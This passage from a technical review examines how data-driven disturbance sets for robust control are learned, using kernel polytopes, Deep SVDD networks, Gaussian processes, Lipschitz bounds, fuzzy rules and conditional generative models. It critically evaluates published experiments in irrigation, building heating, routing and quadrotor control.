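The polytope gave the lowest cost and needed the fewest samples. Its number of calibration samples stays at 59 as the horizon grows, while the number of samples needed grows roughly linearly for the box and quadratically for the scenario method. The polytope's computing time is a concern because the simulated system takes a step every 0.1 seconds, though faster software might reduce it somewhat.

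The gains were smaller in a simulation of heating a building at Cornell University, where the disturbance was the error in the outdoor temperature forecast. Shang and You learned the set from weather data for February to December 2016 and ran the controllers on January to May 2017. Over the five months, the polytope controller used 3.4% less energy than the box controller and 1.6% less than the scenario method. All three controllers remained conservative, since the room was too cold at most 0.54% of the time in any month, far below the permitted 5%.

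Irrigation is slower, so it suits a method that needs heavy computation. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Model Predictive Control of Irrigation Systems with Active Uncertainty Learning*, simulated a controller that keeps soil moisture above 30 mm. Every six hours it plans 48 hours ahead using forecasts of rain and evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants lose to the air. The disturbances are the errors in these two forecasts. The researchers learned a kernel set for each error and made the rain set depend on the forecast (see the next section). They used weather data from Des Moines, Iowa, learning from May to October 2016 and testing on the same months of 2017.

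| Controller | Water used | Time below 30 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weekly schedule | 1,403 mm | 0% |
| Watering when moisture drops below 33 mm | 882 mm | 0% |
| Predictive control that trusts the forecasts | 840 mm | 15.4% |
| Predictive control with a fixed-shape set | 876 mm | 0% |
| Predictive control with learned sets | 856 mm | 0% |

The controller with learned sets used 39% less water than the weekly schedule, but only 3% less than the simple threshold rule and 2% less than the controller with the fixed-shape set. That last 2% may not come from shape alone, because only the learned rain set varied with the forecast. The clearest benefit is over the controller that trusted the forecasts, which used 2% less water than the one with learned sets but let the soil get too dry about one time in seven. The learned sets required solving a problem with 4,247 variables, compared with 147 for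 the fixed-shape set, but this took only 1.18 seconds on average, which is negligible within a six-hour interval.

The coverage guarantee in this study is weaker than it appears. Shang and colleagues aimed for 95% coverage with 99.99% confidence and used 387 of their 729 samples for calibration. The formula requires 392, but the difference hardly matters. A bigger concern is that the samples may not be independent. The six months contain 736 six-hour intervals, which give exactly 729 overlapping windows of eight intervals. If the samples are those windows, neighbouring samples share seven of their eight intervals, and the stated confidence has little basis because only 92 windows fit without overlapping. The season without a violation is better evidence, but it covers only one location.

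### Replacing the kernel with a neural network

In Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), a neural network takes the place of φ. Ruff and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 for detecting anomalies, and Goerigk and Kurtz (2020), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, use it to define sets for robust optimisation. The network f multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each component of the result, and repeats this layer by layer. Training chooses the weight matrices A₁, …, A_L that minimise

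(1/N) Σ ‖f(w_i) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖A_l‖²

The first part pulls the samples' outputs towards a centre c. The second part keeps the weights small, with λ controlling how strongly. After training, the engineer chooses a radius R, and the set is W = {w : ‖f(w) − c‖ ≤ R}.

Since training only rewards outputs close to c, the network can succeed without learning anything. If training could also choose c, it could set c and all the weights to zero. Every disturbance would then map to c, and W would contain everything. Constant terms in the layers allow the same collapse, because the network can then output c for every input. The usual remedy is to fix c before training, at the average output of the untrained network, and to leave out the constant terms. Goerigk and Kurtz also mention penalties that discourage collapse and allow constant terms, such as a penalty on outputs that vary too little within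 a batch.

The radius can be a quantile of the training samples' distances, such as the value that 90% of them do not exceed. As with ν, this percentage describes only the training data. Shang and You point out that their recalibration works for any set of the form f(w) ≤ θ, so an engineer can also apply it with held-out samples to set the radius of a Deep SVDD set.

### Finding the worst case inside a network

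Most networks of this kind use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. The inputs that produce the same on-off pattern form a region with flat sides, and within that region the network is a linear function plus a constant. The points in each region that satisfy ‖f(w) − c‖ ≤ R therefore form a convex piece. Goerigk and Kurtz prove that the whole set is a finite union of such pieces, which may be separate.

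The number of pieces can be vast. With n disturbance components and L layers of d ReLUs, the upper bound is d^(nL). For two layers of 50 ReLUs, that is 6.25 million with two components and about 10³⁴ with ten. A piece can also be unbounded, if its region extends forever in some direction and the network's output doesn't change in that direction. The set then contains arbitrarily large disturbances, and an engineer would have to intersect it with a known physical limit.

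Goerigk and Kurtz show that finding the worst disturbance in such a set is strongly NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, even when the numbers are small. Their proof starts from another strongly NP-hard problem, deciding whether 3m numbers can be split into m groups of three with equal sums. They build a network whose set encodes the possible groupings, so a fast algorithm for finding the worst disturbance would also solve the grouping problem quickly. Because the proof uses specially built networks, it doesn't show that the problem is this hard for every trained network.

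In practice, the search can be written as a mixed-integer program, which combines continuous unknowns with on-off choices. The continuous unknowns are the disturbance and the output of each layer. A yes-or-no variable for each ReLU records whether it is on, and further constraints tie these variables to the layer outputs and keep the final output within R of the centre. The robust problem is then solved in rounds:

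1. Find the best decision for a short list of disturbances.
2. Search W for the disturbance that is worst for that decision.
3. If it violates a limit, add it to the list and repeat. Otherwise stop.

In their experiments, Goerigk and Kurtz used a quicker search that examines only the on-off patterns found in the training data. It has no yes-or-no variables and solves at most one convex problem per training sample. However, it can miss a worse disturbance in a piece of W that contains no training sample, so the resulting decisions are not guaranteed to withstand every disturbance in the set.

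Representing a set as separate pieces has no benefit if the cost and the limits are linear in the disturbance, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull. A network can then help only by giving a tighter hull. Goerigk and Kurtz expect larger gains in multi-stage problems, where later decisions respond to disturbances already observed and this equivalence no longer holds.

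### Networks, kernels and convex hulls compared

Goerigk and Kurtz first compared networks with kernel polytopes on random data. They generated 270 data sets from single Gaussians, mixtures of two Gaussians, and polytopes. Each set had 250 to 1,000 training samples with 10, 20 or 40 components per sample, and five per cent of the training samples were artificial outliers. The task was to choose quantities that minimise the worst-case cost when unit costs are uncertain, and they tested the solutions on 10,000 new samples. They trained the networks with a loss that pulled in samples just inside the 90% boundary and pushed out those just beyond it, instead of the Deep SVDD objective.

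Average costs were 4% to 55% higher with the kernel sets than with the networks across configurations. The gaps were smallest for mixtures of two Gaussians, where one might expect a non-convex set to help most. Finding a decision after training took 23 to 1,117 seconds with the networks and less than 4 seconds with the kernel sets.

The comparison may have been unfair to the kernel sets. The paper gives their setting as 1 − ν = 0.1 and describes it as a 90% quantile, but a set with that ν would cover only about 10% of the training data. This may be a misprint. If the software ran with that value, the paper compared a set meant to hold 90% of the data with one that held about 10%. A second experiment adds to the doubt, because the smallest kernel set gave decisions that were more robust and had lower cost than those from larger kernel sets. Enlarging a set normally makes decisions more robust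 but raises their cost, as it did for the networks.

The other test used real travel times from Chicago. The disturbance had 189 components, one for each road segment in the inner city, and the task was to choose a route between two points. Goerigk and Kurtz trained on 570 weekend observations and tested on 571 others. For ten pairs of start and end points, they compared a network, a kernel polytope and the convex hull of the training data.

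The network's routes were clearly better than the kernel's for five pairs. Results for the other five were mixed, with the network slightly ahead on three and the kernel on two. The kernel set also contained negative travel times, which are unrealistic. Its routes often included loops, and two of the ten still did after the researchers restricted the set to non-negative values.

The convex hull did well overall. It clearly beat both learned sets on one pair but was worse than the network on some others. It found a route in 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 795 for the network and 1,498 for the kernel. These traffic data contained little noise, so a one-class method had few outliers to remove.

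## How can the set vary with the state?

A single disturbance set for the whole road will be either too large for the sheltered stretch or too small for the bridge. A state-dependent set W(x) avoids both problems. In the irrigation study described earlier, the possible error similarly depended on the forecast, because a forecast of 2 mm can overstate the rain by at most 2 mm. However, the engineer must now estimate a set at every state the system might reach, including states where the log has few or no samples.

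### Slices of a joint one-class set

The obvious construction reuses a one-class method. Each log entry becomes a pair (x, w), a state and the residual observed there. The method encloses the pairs in a joint set J, and the disturbance set at x is the slice of J at that state:

W(x) = {w : (x, w) ∈ J}

The trouble is that J leaves out rare pairs, and a pair can be rare simply because the system seldom visits the state. With a Gaussian kernel and plenty of data, J roughly contains the pairs whose density exceeds some threshold t. The density of a pair is p(x) · p(w | x), where p(x) measures how often the log visits x and p(w | x) is the density of the disturbance there. The slice is therefore

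W(x) ≈ {w : p(w | x) ≥ t / p(x)}

As p(x) falls, the threshold rises and the slice narrows. Suppose the disturbance has the same Gaussian distribution at every state, with standard deviation σ, and the slice reaches ±3σ at the most visited state.

| Visits compared with the busiest state | Half-width of the slice | Coverage at that state |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.0σ | 99.7% |
| 10 times fewer | 2.1σ | 96% |
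| 50 times fewer | 1.1σ | 72% |
| 100 times fewer | Empty | 0% |

The effect is worse on the windy road because the rare state also has the strongest gusts. If 5% of the log comes from the bridge, a one-class set with ν = 0.05 can leave out every bridge gust and still contain 95% of the pairs. The bridge gusts are the most likely to be excluded because they are few and spread over four times the range.

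An empty slice W(x) is more dangerous than a small one. A robust controller requires its limits to hold for every w in W(x), and any plan meets that requirement if W(x) is empty. An optimiser minimising its objective will then favour routes through states with no data, which makes policy-induced shift worse.

An engineer can replace the slice with a cautious outer set wherever p(x) is low, but must then choose a cut-off for p(x). The alternative is to model the distribution of the disturbance given the state, so that disturbances are not excluded just because the state is rare. Conditional generative models, covered in the next section, and Gaussian process regression both do this.

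### Gaussian process boxes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the disturbances at states x and x′ are correlated, and then updates the distribution with the logged residuals. A common kernel is k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), where σ_f is the typical size of the disturbance assumed before any data arrive and ℓ is the distance over which the disturbance changes noticeably.

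For one disturbance component with a prior mean of zero, the updated mean and variance at x are

d̄(x) = k(x, X) (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ r

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k(X, x)

where X lists the logged states, r the residuals, K the kernel values between logged states, and σ_n is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The subtracted term is large near the data and almost zero far from them, so the uncertainty returns to σ_f at unvisited states.

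Suppose a crosswind is steady over time but varies along the road, with σ_f = 0.2, ℓ = 20 m and σ_n = 0.02, and the log contains a single residual of 0.10.

| Distance from the sample | Mean | σ(x) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.099 | 0.020 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| 20 m | 0.060 | 0.159 | −0.25 to 0.37 |
| 60 m | 0.001 | 0.200 | −0.39 to 0.39 |

The set widens where data are missing, whereas the slice of a joint one-class set would vanish.

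Fisac and colleagues model each of the n_d disturbance components as an independent Gaussian process and take the product of the intervals d̄_j(x) ± zσ_j(x), which is a box. If the box is to hold with probability p, each interval must hold with probability p^(1/n_d), because independent probabilities multiply. This gives

z = √2 · erf⁻¹(p^(1/n_d))

where erf is the Gauss error function, and erf(z/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −z and z. For p = 0.95 and n_d = 2, each interval needs a probability of √0.95 = 0.9747, so z ≈ 2.24. With one component z is 1.96, and with ten it is 2.80.

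An ellipsoid with the same probability is smaller than the box. In two dimensions the box has about 6% more area than the 95% ellipse, but in ten dimensions it has nearly six times the volume of the ellipsoid. The box is easier to handle because each component has its own limits.

The probability p applies to one state at a time, so the chance of an error somewhere grows with the number of states a plan visits. Ramadan and Givigi (2026), in *Learning-Based Shrinking Disturbance-Invariant Tubes for State- and Input-Dependent Uncertainty*, place a finite grid of anchor points over the states and inputs. They divide the permitted error probability among the anchors, then add a margin for the gaps between them. With 1,000 anchors and a total error probability of 5%, each ellipse must contain the disturbance at its anchor with probability 99.995%. In two dimensions, this increases the ellipse's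 radius from 2.45 to 4.45 standard deviations, before the margin is added. The margin depends on how fast the mean and σ(x) can change between anchors, and the paper leaves robust estimation of those rates to future work.

The value of σ(x) also depends on the kernel settings, which Fisac and colleagues refit to each new batch of data. The formula for σ(x) does not account for errors in these settings, so a short, uneventful log can produce a σ(x) that is too small even at states the vehicle has not visited.

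Every change to W(x) also requires a new safety calculation. Fisac and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi analysis (explained in a later section), and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state components. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) sped up this calculation for a ten-dimensional quadcopter model in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. Even after they split the model into three smaller ones, one update took 3.1 hours. Starting from the previous solution and refining a coarse grid cut this to about two minutes. In simulated flights with learned wind bounds, updates averaged nearly three and a half minutes, and the wind could change again in that time.

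### Unknown functions and random gusts

In the model of Fisac and colleagues, the disturbance at a given state is always the same, and σ(x) measures the engineer's uncertainty about it, which shrinks with more data. A random gust differs on each visit to the same state, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that variation. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric.

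Confusing the two produces a set that covers fewer disturbances as data accumulate. Suppose the car records 100 independent gusts at one spot on the bridge, distributed uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the Gaussian process treats this scatter as measurement noise, σ(x) falls to about 0.23/√100 = 0.023, and the 95% interval is only ±0.045 around the average. That interval is good for the average gust but covers only about 11% of individual gusts. With 10,000 samples, it would cover about 1%.

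Bonzanini, Paulson and Mesbah, in *Safe Learning-based Model Predictive Control under State- and Input-dependent Uncertainty*, model the disturbance as an unknown function plus random process noise, and build an ellipsoid from the sum of the two covariances. On the bridge this gives ±1.96 × √(0.023² + 0.23²), or about ±0.45, which contains every possible gust. Their simulation sets the process noise to zero, so it doesn't test this combination.

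Herbert and colleagues say that Gaussian process regression can capture both limited data and inherent randomness. To do so, the interval must include the noise variance as well as σ²(x), and the noise variance must be correct at each state. A standard Gaussian process uses the same noise variance at every state. If 90% of the gusts in the log come from the sheltered stretch and 10% from the bridge, their combined standard deviation is 0.091, and the interval is about ±0.18. This interval is nearly twice as wide as necessary on the sheltered stretch, yet covers only 45% of the gusts on the bridge.

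Ramadan and Givigi distinguish randomness that is the same everywhere, an unknown fixed function, and randomness whose distribution changes with the state and input. They say their method targets the last, but their kernel has a single noise variance for each disturbance component. As Fisac and colleagues point out, when the kernel settings are fixed, the predicted variance depends only on where the measurements were made, not on their values. Widely scattered residuals on the bridge would therefore not widen the set there. An engineer who needs the set to widen must model the noise variance as a function of the state.

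Even with the right variance, a Gaussian set leaves out some probability. Bonzanini and colleagues assume that the disturbance always stays inside the learned ellipsoid, and use this to prove that their controller keeps within its limits. They acknowledge that the assumption does not formally hold, because a Gaussian is unbounded, but argue that real disturbances are bounded and that the assumption is useful in practice. Their example uses a 99% set, so with random disturbances the risk of at least one falling outside the set would still grow with each step.

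### Bounds on how fast the disturbance changes

A known limit on how quickly the disturbance varies with the state can replace the probability model. Bujarbaruah, Nair and Borrelli (2019), in *A Semi-Definite Programming Approach to Robust Adaptive MPC under State Dependent Uncertainty*, assume that the disturbance is a fixed function with a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that between two states it changes by at most L times their distance. Each logged pair (x_i, w_i) then confines the disturbance at x to a ball, and all the balls must contain it:

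W(x) = ⋂ {w : ‖w − w_i‖ ≤ L‖x − x_i‖}

Suppose the steady crosswind changes by at most L = 0.01 per metre, and the car measured 0.10 at the 100 m mark and 0.25 at 120 m. At 110 m, the first sample allows 0 to 0.20 and the second allows 0.15 to 0.35, so the disturbance is between 0.15 and 0.20. At 150 m, the two samples together allow anything from −0.05 to 0.55. The set widens away from the data, as it does with a Gaussian process, but this set is certain to contain the disturbance at every state if L is correct.

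Checking whether the intervals overlap doesn't always detect a value of L that is too small. With L = 0.005, the two intervals at 110 m don't overlap, which exposes the error. With L = 0.008, they do overlap, and the set could exclude the true disturbance without warning.

The method as it stands fails when gusts are random, because two different gusts at the same spot give two balls of radius zero that do not intersect. If the random part never exceeds a known size n̄, the engineer can restore the guarantee by adding 2n̄ to every radius, since two disturbances at the same state can differ by that much. For logged bridge gusts ranging from −0.30 to 0.38 and n̄ = 0.4, the set runs from −0.42 to 0.50, which contains the true range. More samples at the same spot shrink the set towards that range but never below it.

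Bujarbaruah and colleagues tested their noise-free version in simulation on a two-state system. They started with no bound on the disturbance, so the controller had no safe set of states in which to end its plan. After 30 steps of random inputs, the learned bound was tight enough for such a set to exist. In the trajectory they show, the controller then stayed within its limits, and the safe set grew as more data arrived. They did not compare the method with a fixed bound or a Gaussian process. The method needs a sample near every state of interest. Estimating the crosswind to within ±0.05 everywhere would require a measurement within 5 m of every point, or about 100 per kilometre, and that number multiplies if the disturbance also depends on speed.

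### Expert rules

Surma and Jamshidnejad start from human knowledge instead of a large log. They describe the set by a few parameters, such as the half-widths of a box, and a fuzzy model computes each parameter from rules of the form "if the state is of this type, the parameter is h(x)". A state can belong partly to several types, so the model averages the rules' outputs, weighted by the degrees of membership μ_l(x):

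θ(x) = Σ μ_l(x) h_l(x) / Σ μ_l(x)

For the car, one rule might set the half-width to 0.1 on the sheltered road and another to 0.4 on the bridge. At a point that is 75% sheltered road and 25% bridge, the model gives a half-width of 0.175. If the wind is already at full strength there, this interval covers fewer than half of the gusts.

The engineer can begin with cautious rules and tune them during operation. Surma and Jamshidnejad argue that this suits unknown environments, where a neural network would first need an extensive data set. But their robustness proof requires the fuzzy set to contain the real disturbances at every state, and neither expert opinion nor tuning ensures that. An expert can judge average conditions well but misjudge the extremes, which matter most for robustness.

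Their reported advantage over a fixed bound in simulated search-and-rescue scenarios comes partly from the controller's ability to shrink the disturbance set by slowing down, which a fixed set does not allow. If the disturbance grows with speed, the controller can slow down to pass through a narrow corridor that would be infeasible at full speed. Bonzanini and colleagues found a similar benefit with a Gaussian process trained on only five samples. In their two-state simulation, the state-dependent set gave a larger safe region than the worst-case set, and the controller could operate closer to the limit.

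### When the set depends on the states it produces

A state-dependent set creates a circular problem. The disturbances determine which states the system reaches, and those states determine which disturbances it meets.

For a plan of fixed length, the controller can avoid the circle by working forwards in time. Surma and Jamshidnejad compute the tube, the sequence of sets around the planned trajectory, in three operations per step:

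1. Move the current set of possible errors through the steering law, ignoring disturbances.
2. Collect the disturbances possible at any state in the current cross-section of the tube.
3. Add every such disturbance to every moved error.

Take the earlier car with the uncertain steering factor, whose model factor is 0.4725 and whose disturbance can reach 0.1 + 0.0475|e|. If the error is at most b now, then at the next step it is at most

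0.4725b + 0.1 + 0.0475b = 0.52b + 0.1

The error bound starts at zero and grows to 0.10, 0.152, 0.179 and so on. Each step uses only the states from the previous step, so the calculation is not circular.

For a guarantee that lasts indefinitely, the engineer must also find a robust positively invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves, but the disturbances to check depend on the set being sought. Surma and Jamshidnejad, like Bujarbaruah and colleagues, avoid this problem at the end of the plan by returning to one worst-case disturbance set for all permitted states. For |e| ≤ 1, the car's worst-case disturbance is 0.1475, which gives an error limit of 0.1475/(1 − 0.4725) = 0.280.

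Fixed-point iteration gives a bound about a quarter lower than the worst-case one. The engineer starts with a set that is too large, computes where the system can go from it, and repeats the calculation with the result. From b = 1, the bound falls to 0.62, 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27, and converges to 0.208, the solution of 0.52b + 0.1 = b. The engineer can stop early because each interval along the way is already invariant.

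The starting set must map into itself. Suppose the steering halves the error e, but the disturbance can reach 0.1 + 0.5e². If the current error bound is b, the next is 0.5b + 0.1 + 0.5b², which equals b when b is 0.276 or 0.724. Starting from 0.7, the bound shrinks towards 0.276, but starting from 1, it grows to 1.1 and keeps growing.

Ramadan and Givigi build this iteration into a learning procedure:

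1. Fit a Gaussian process to the data, form an ellipsoid for each state and input, and enclose it in a polytope.
2. Freeze these disturbance sets for the whole learning epoch.
3. Describe the system by triples of state, extra control input and disturbance, and let the set G contain every triple in which the disturbance is possible for that state and input.
4. Start from a set of triples that maps into itself and iterate until it stops shrinking.
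5. Keep only the state part of the result and use it as the cross-section of the tube.
6. Collect more data, refit the Gaussian process, and repeat.

The convergence proof relies on order. A larger set of states collects a larger union of disturbance sets, and so leads to a larger set of next states. If the starting set maps into itself, every later set lies inside the one before, and the sequence converges to a set that maps exactly onto itself. Ramadan and Givigi say that state dependence destroys this order unless the problem is rewritten in triples. But their argument for the triples works equally well for the states alone, as it does for the car. The disturbance sets must stay frozen, because relearning W partway through would change the rule between iterations. Bonzanini and colleagues also used frozen sets in 2020, working backwards from the permitted states to find those that the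 controller can keep safe. Their example converged in four iterations.

In the equations as printed, each new triple combines the new state with the disturbance that has just acted, and the iteration discards the triple if that disturbance is impossible at the new state. For example, a gust of 0.4 on the last step of the bridge carries the car onto the sheltered stretch, where such a gust cannot occur. The iteration could therefore discard a large error that does happen, and the claim that the final set is invariant would need an extra condition to rule this out.

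The tubes shrink from one epoch to the next only if each new disturbance set lies inside the old one. Ramadan and Givigi expect this because the variance falls as data accumulate, but the mean can also move. If an interval of 0 ± 0.4 becomes 0.3 ± 0.2, it is half as wide but extends to 0.5, beyond the old limit of 0.4. The quadrotor flight with the overly permissive 10-second set is a practical counterexample, because learning from 20 seconds of data made the safe region smaller.

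The published test is a simulation of a vehicle moving in a plane, with disturbances from drag and imperfect actuators. Ramadan and Givigi report 55.4% less conservatism than worst-case methods, but do not define the measure or give the coverage of the learned sets. The final invariant set has 1,466 faces, although the state has only four components. Ramadan and Givigi prove that a control rule exists that keeps the vehicle inside this set, but leave computing it in practice to future work.

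## Can a generative model define the set?

A conditional generative model avoids the vanishing slices of a joint one-class set. It starts from a latent variable z, a list of random numbers usually drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. A neural network g then turns z and a condition c into a realistic output. To get a set instead of single samples, an engineer limits z to a ball of radius ε and collects everything the network can produce from it:

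W(c) = {g(z, c) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

On the windy road, c is the position s. Suppose training has found the exact generator g(z, s) = b(s)(2Φ(z) − 1), where b(s) is 0.1 on the sheltered stretch and 0.4 on the bridge, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Then 2Φ(z) − 1 is uniform between −1 and 1, so the generator's output has the same distribution as the gusts. A ball of radius 1.96 contains 95% of the values of z, so the set is ±0.095 on the sheltered stretch and ±0.38 on the bridge, with 95% coverage on both. A real network has to learn b(s) from the log, and its estimate for the bridge can be wrong if few samples come from there.

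### Learning from pairs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, developed this construction for image classifiers. Their data are pairs consisting of an image c and an altered version y, such as the same picture in fog. They train a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which has three networks:

- The encoder takes both images and gives a Gaussian distribution over z with mean m(y, c).
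- The prior network takes only c and gives another Gaussian, with mean μ(c) and standard deviation σ(c).
- The decoder g takes z and c and produces an altered image.

Training maximises

E[log p(y | z, c)] − KL(encoder ‖ prior)

The expectation is over values of z drawn from the encoder, and it rewards the decoder for reproducing y. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior network's. Penalising it keeps the codes of real alterations in the region that the prior network predicts from c alone.

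The learned set is the decoder's output over a ball that the prior network has shifted and stretched:

S(c) = {g(μ(c) + σ(c)u, c) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε}

Wong and Kolter choose the smallest ε that contains the mean code of every pair in a held-out validation set:

ε = max ‖(m(y_i, c_i) − μ(c_i)) / σ(c_i)‖

They would rather the set be too large than too small, because one that is too small would understate what an attacker can do.

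"Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning" requires two properties of a learned set. The "necessary subset" property holds when the set contains an image within a small error of each real altered image, which matters for worst-case training. The "sufficient likelihood" property holds when real alterations have a high probability under the model, which matters when the engineer draws random samples from it.

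Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained CVAE has both properties. For the first, suppose the average squared reconstruction error for a pair is D, and a ball contains 95% of the encoder's probability. Some code in that ball must have an error of at most D/0.95, because otherwise the average would exceed D. The KL penalty then limits how far this code can be from the centre of the prior network's ball. The bound for sufficient likelihood is much looser and contains a factor that grows exponentially with the KL limits. Both theorems apply to pairs on which training has reached the assumed accuracy, so they don't guarantee coverage for new pairs.

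### What the image experiments found

The main experiment used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, with 12 kinds of corruption such as blur, snow and fog. On test images, the mean squared error between the real corrupted image and the closest image in the learned set was about 0.005. Wong and Kolter then trained classifiers in several ways and measured their accuracy. The worst-case columns below show accuracy on the most damaging images found by a search of the learned set, within radii that contain half and three quarters of the codes of real corruptions.

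| Training data | Real corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Real corrupted images | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The worst-case columns favour the last method because it trained against the same set that the test uses. On real corruptions, which are a fairer test, the learned set helped by 3 to 5 percentage points, but training on random samples from the set worked as well as training on worst cases.

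In another experiment, models identified materials in photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. Compared with training on the real photographs, worst-case training raised accuracy against the full learned set from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowered accuracy under real lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%. At the full radius, the search had begun to produce images with dark shadows over objects, so part of the added robustness may be against lighting that seldom occurs.

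All these results concern image perturbations. No physical system responds to the disturbance, and a classifier's mistakes don't change the next image it receives.

### Replacing the image with a state

For a disturbance set, the condition c becomes the state x and the output y becomes the residual w. The log already contains these (x, w) pairs, and Wong and Kolter's theory allows any kind of condition, but several details still need to change.

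The CVAE assumes noise around the decoder's output, and Wong and Kolter fix the variance of this noise at 1 and leave it out of the set. If an engineer did the same for gusts between −0.4 and 0.4, the assumed noise would be larger than the gusts. With the full KL penalty, the training loss would be lowest when the decoder ignored z and always returned the average gust, so W(x) would shrink to a single point. The engineer can avoid this by rescaling the residuals, learning the noise variance or reducing the KL penalty, which Wong and Kolter multiplied by 0.01 in their CIFAR10 experiment. The engineer must then add any remaining decoder noise to the set.

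A decoder can also produce a narrow set at states outside the logged data. A Gaussian process returns to its prior uncertainty there, but a decoder has no such default. Policy-induced shift makes such states likely, so the engineer needs a separate check on whether x resembles the training data.

Cosner and colleagues trained a CVAE on residuals, conditioned on the state. In a simple simulation, three minutes of data were enough for it to learn how the mean and covariance of the disturbance varied with position. A diffusion model, which generates samples by removing noise in many small steps, was about as accurate but nearly 100 times slower. Their controller ran at 100 Hz on the onboard computer of a quadrotor carrying an unmodelled hanging load. The controller used only the mean and covariance of the CVAE's output, so the flights did not test a latent-ball set.

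### Normalizing flows and exact membership

It is hard to tell whether a given disturbance belongs to a CVAE set. The engineer has to search the ball for a z that produces it, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such z exists.

The difficulty also affects coverage claims. In *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization*, Brenner, Khorramfar and colleagues (2024) use an unconditional autoencoder to plan for uncertain electricity demand and similar problems. They encode held-out samples, choose a radius large enough to include enough of the codes, and state that the decoded set has the corresponding coverage. But the decoder may not reproduce a sample exactly from its code. The codes also have fewer components than the data, so the decoded set is a thin surface, and a new sample has zero probability of lying exactly on it if the data have a continuous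 density. The engineer could measure the decoder's error on the held-out samples and thicken the set accordingly.

A normalizing flow avoids both problems because it is invertible, with as many latent components as disturbance components. To test whether w is in the set, the engineer runs the flow backwards from w to get z and checks whether ‖z‖ ≤ ε. The flow preserves probability, so under the model the set has the same probability as the ball ‖z‖ ≤ ε has under the Gaussian. With two components this is 1 − exp(−ε²/2), which is 95% when ε² = 5.99.

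Wedemeyer, Cramer and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index*, build their sets from a flow called RealNVP. For two components, one block of the flow leaves z₁ unchanged and replaces z₂ with

z₂′ = s(z₁, c) · z₂ + t(z₁, c)

where a small network computes the positive scale s and the shift t. The inverse is (z₂′ − t)/s, which requires only the same network, since z₁ is known. Successive blocks alternate which component they change, and together they can produce complicated shapes.

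Wedemeyer and colleagues look for the largest ball whose outputs all satisfy the system's limits, rather than fixing the radius in advance. They use the squared radius as a flexibility index, a measure of how much uncertainty the system can tolerate. Higher coverage therefore means the method has found a larger share of the real disturbances to be safe. They compared flows with hypercubes on artificial data shaped like two crescents, with each sample labeled by crescent.

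| Data | Coverage of flow | Coverage of hypercube |
|---|---|---|
| Both crescents, label unknown | 61% | 69% |
| First crescent | 79% | 40% |
| Second crescent | 75% | 52% |

The flow outperformed the hypercubes only when it was given the label. The hypercubes were also at a disadvantage on the separate crescents, because each was centred on the mean, which lies in the hollow of a crescent. The flow's predicted coverages of 79% and 76% agreed with the measured ones, but these flows were trained on 100,000 samples. In a separate test with 1,000 samples, the predictions were up to 5 percentage points too low.

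The random training seed mattered more. With a different seed, coverage of the first crescent fell from 79% to 51%, and a few of the flows in the study covered less than the hypercube. Wedemeyer and colleagues suggest training several flows and keeping the one with the highest coverage. Ranking them by predicted coverage favours flows that overestimate it, so the comparison should use held-out data. The next section explains how to recalibrate a set on such data.

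They also scheduled power generation for a simplified German grid with three nodes, training on renewable output from 2013 to 2017 and testing on 2018. Given only the previous hour's output, the flow and a hypercube each produced workable schedules in 71% of cases. Adding the time of day and day of the year raised the flow's success rate to 91%. A hypercube centred on the same flow's prediction reached 90%, so nearly all the benefit came from predicting the centre rather than the shape.

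### Missing modes and false bridges

A generative model can leave out an entire kind of disturbance. This may happen in training, if the kind is rare, or later, when the engineer reduces the radius of the latent ball. In Wong and Kolter's experiment, each type of corruption occupied its own range of distances from the ball's centre. Reducing the radius from 28 to 5 kept all the motion blur but removed frost, fog and snow. If the bridge gusts on the windy road had the outermost codes, a ball with 95% coverage could omit most of them. The engineer should measure coverage separately for each known kind of disturbance.

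The opposite error is to include disturbances that never occur. A continuous network maps a ball to a connected set, so a single ball cannot produce two separate clusters. In the unlabelled crescent data, the flow joined the crescents with a narrow bridge. For ring-shaped data, it produced a C-shaped set that left out a small section of the ring, and its coverage was 79%.

A bridge between clusters does not make the design more cautious if the limits are linear in the disturbance and the bridge stays within the clusters' convex hull. If the limits are nonlinear, the worst case can lie in the bridge, which makes the design too cautious.

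Wedemeyer and colleagues suggest training a separate flow for each cluster, which requires one worst-case search per cluster. *Data-Driven Contextual Optimization with Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) instead starts the flow from a mixture of several Gaussians, which could supply one ball per cluster, although the paper uses the model for sampling. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Mixture of Gaussian Processes* (Wu and Ning, 2025) fits a separate Gaussian process to each mode and infers the number of modes from the data. Its controller reduced cost by 17% in a numerical example and 4% in a quadrotor simulation, compared with a controller based on a single Gaussian process.

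### Errors that the worst-case search finds

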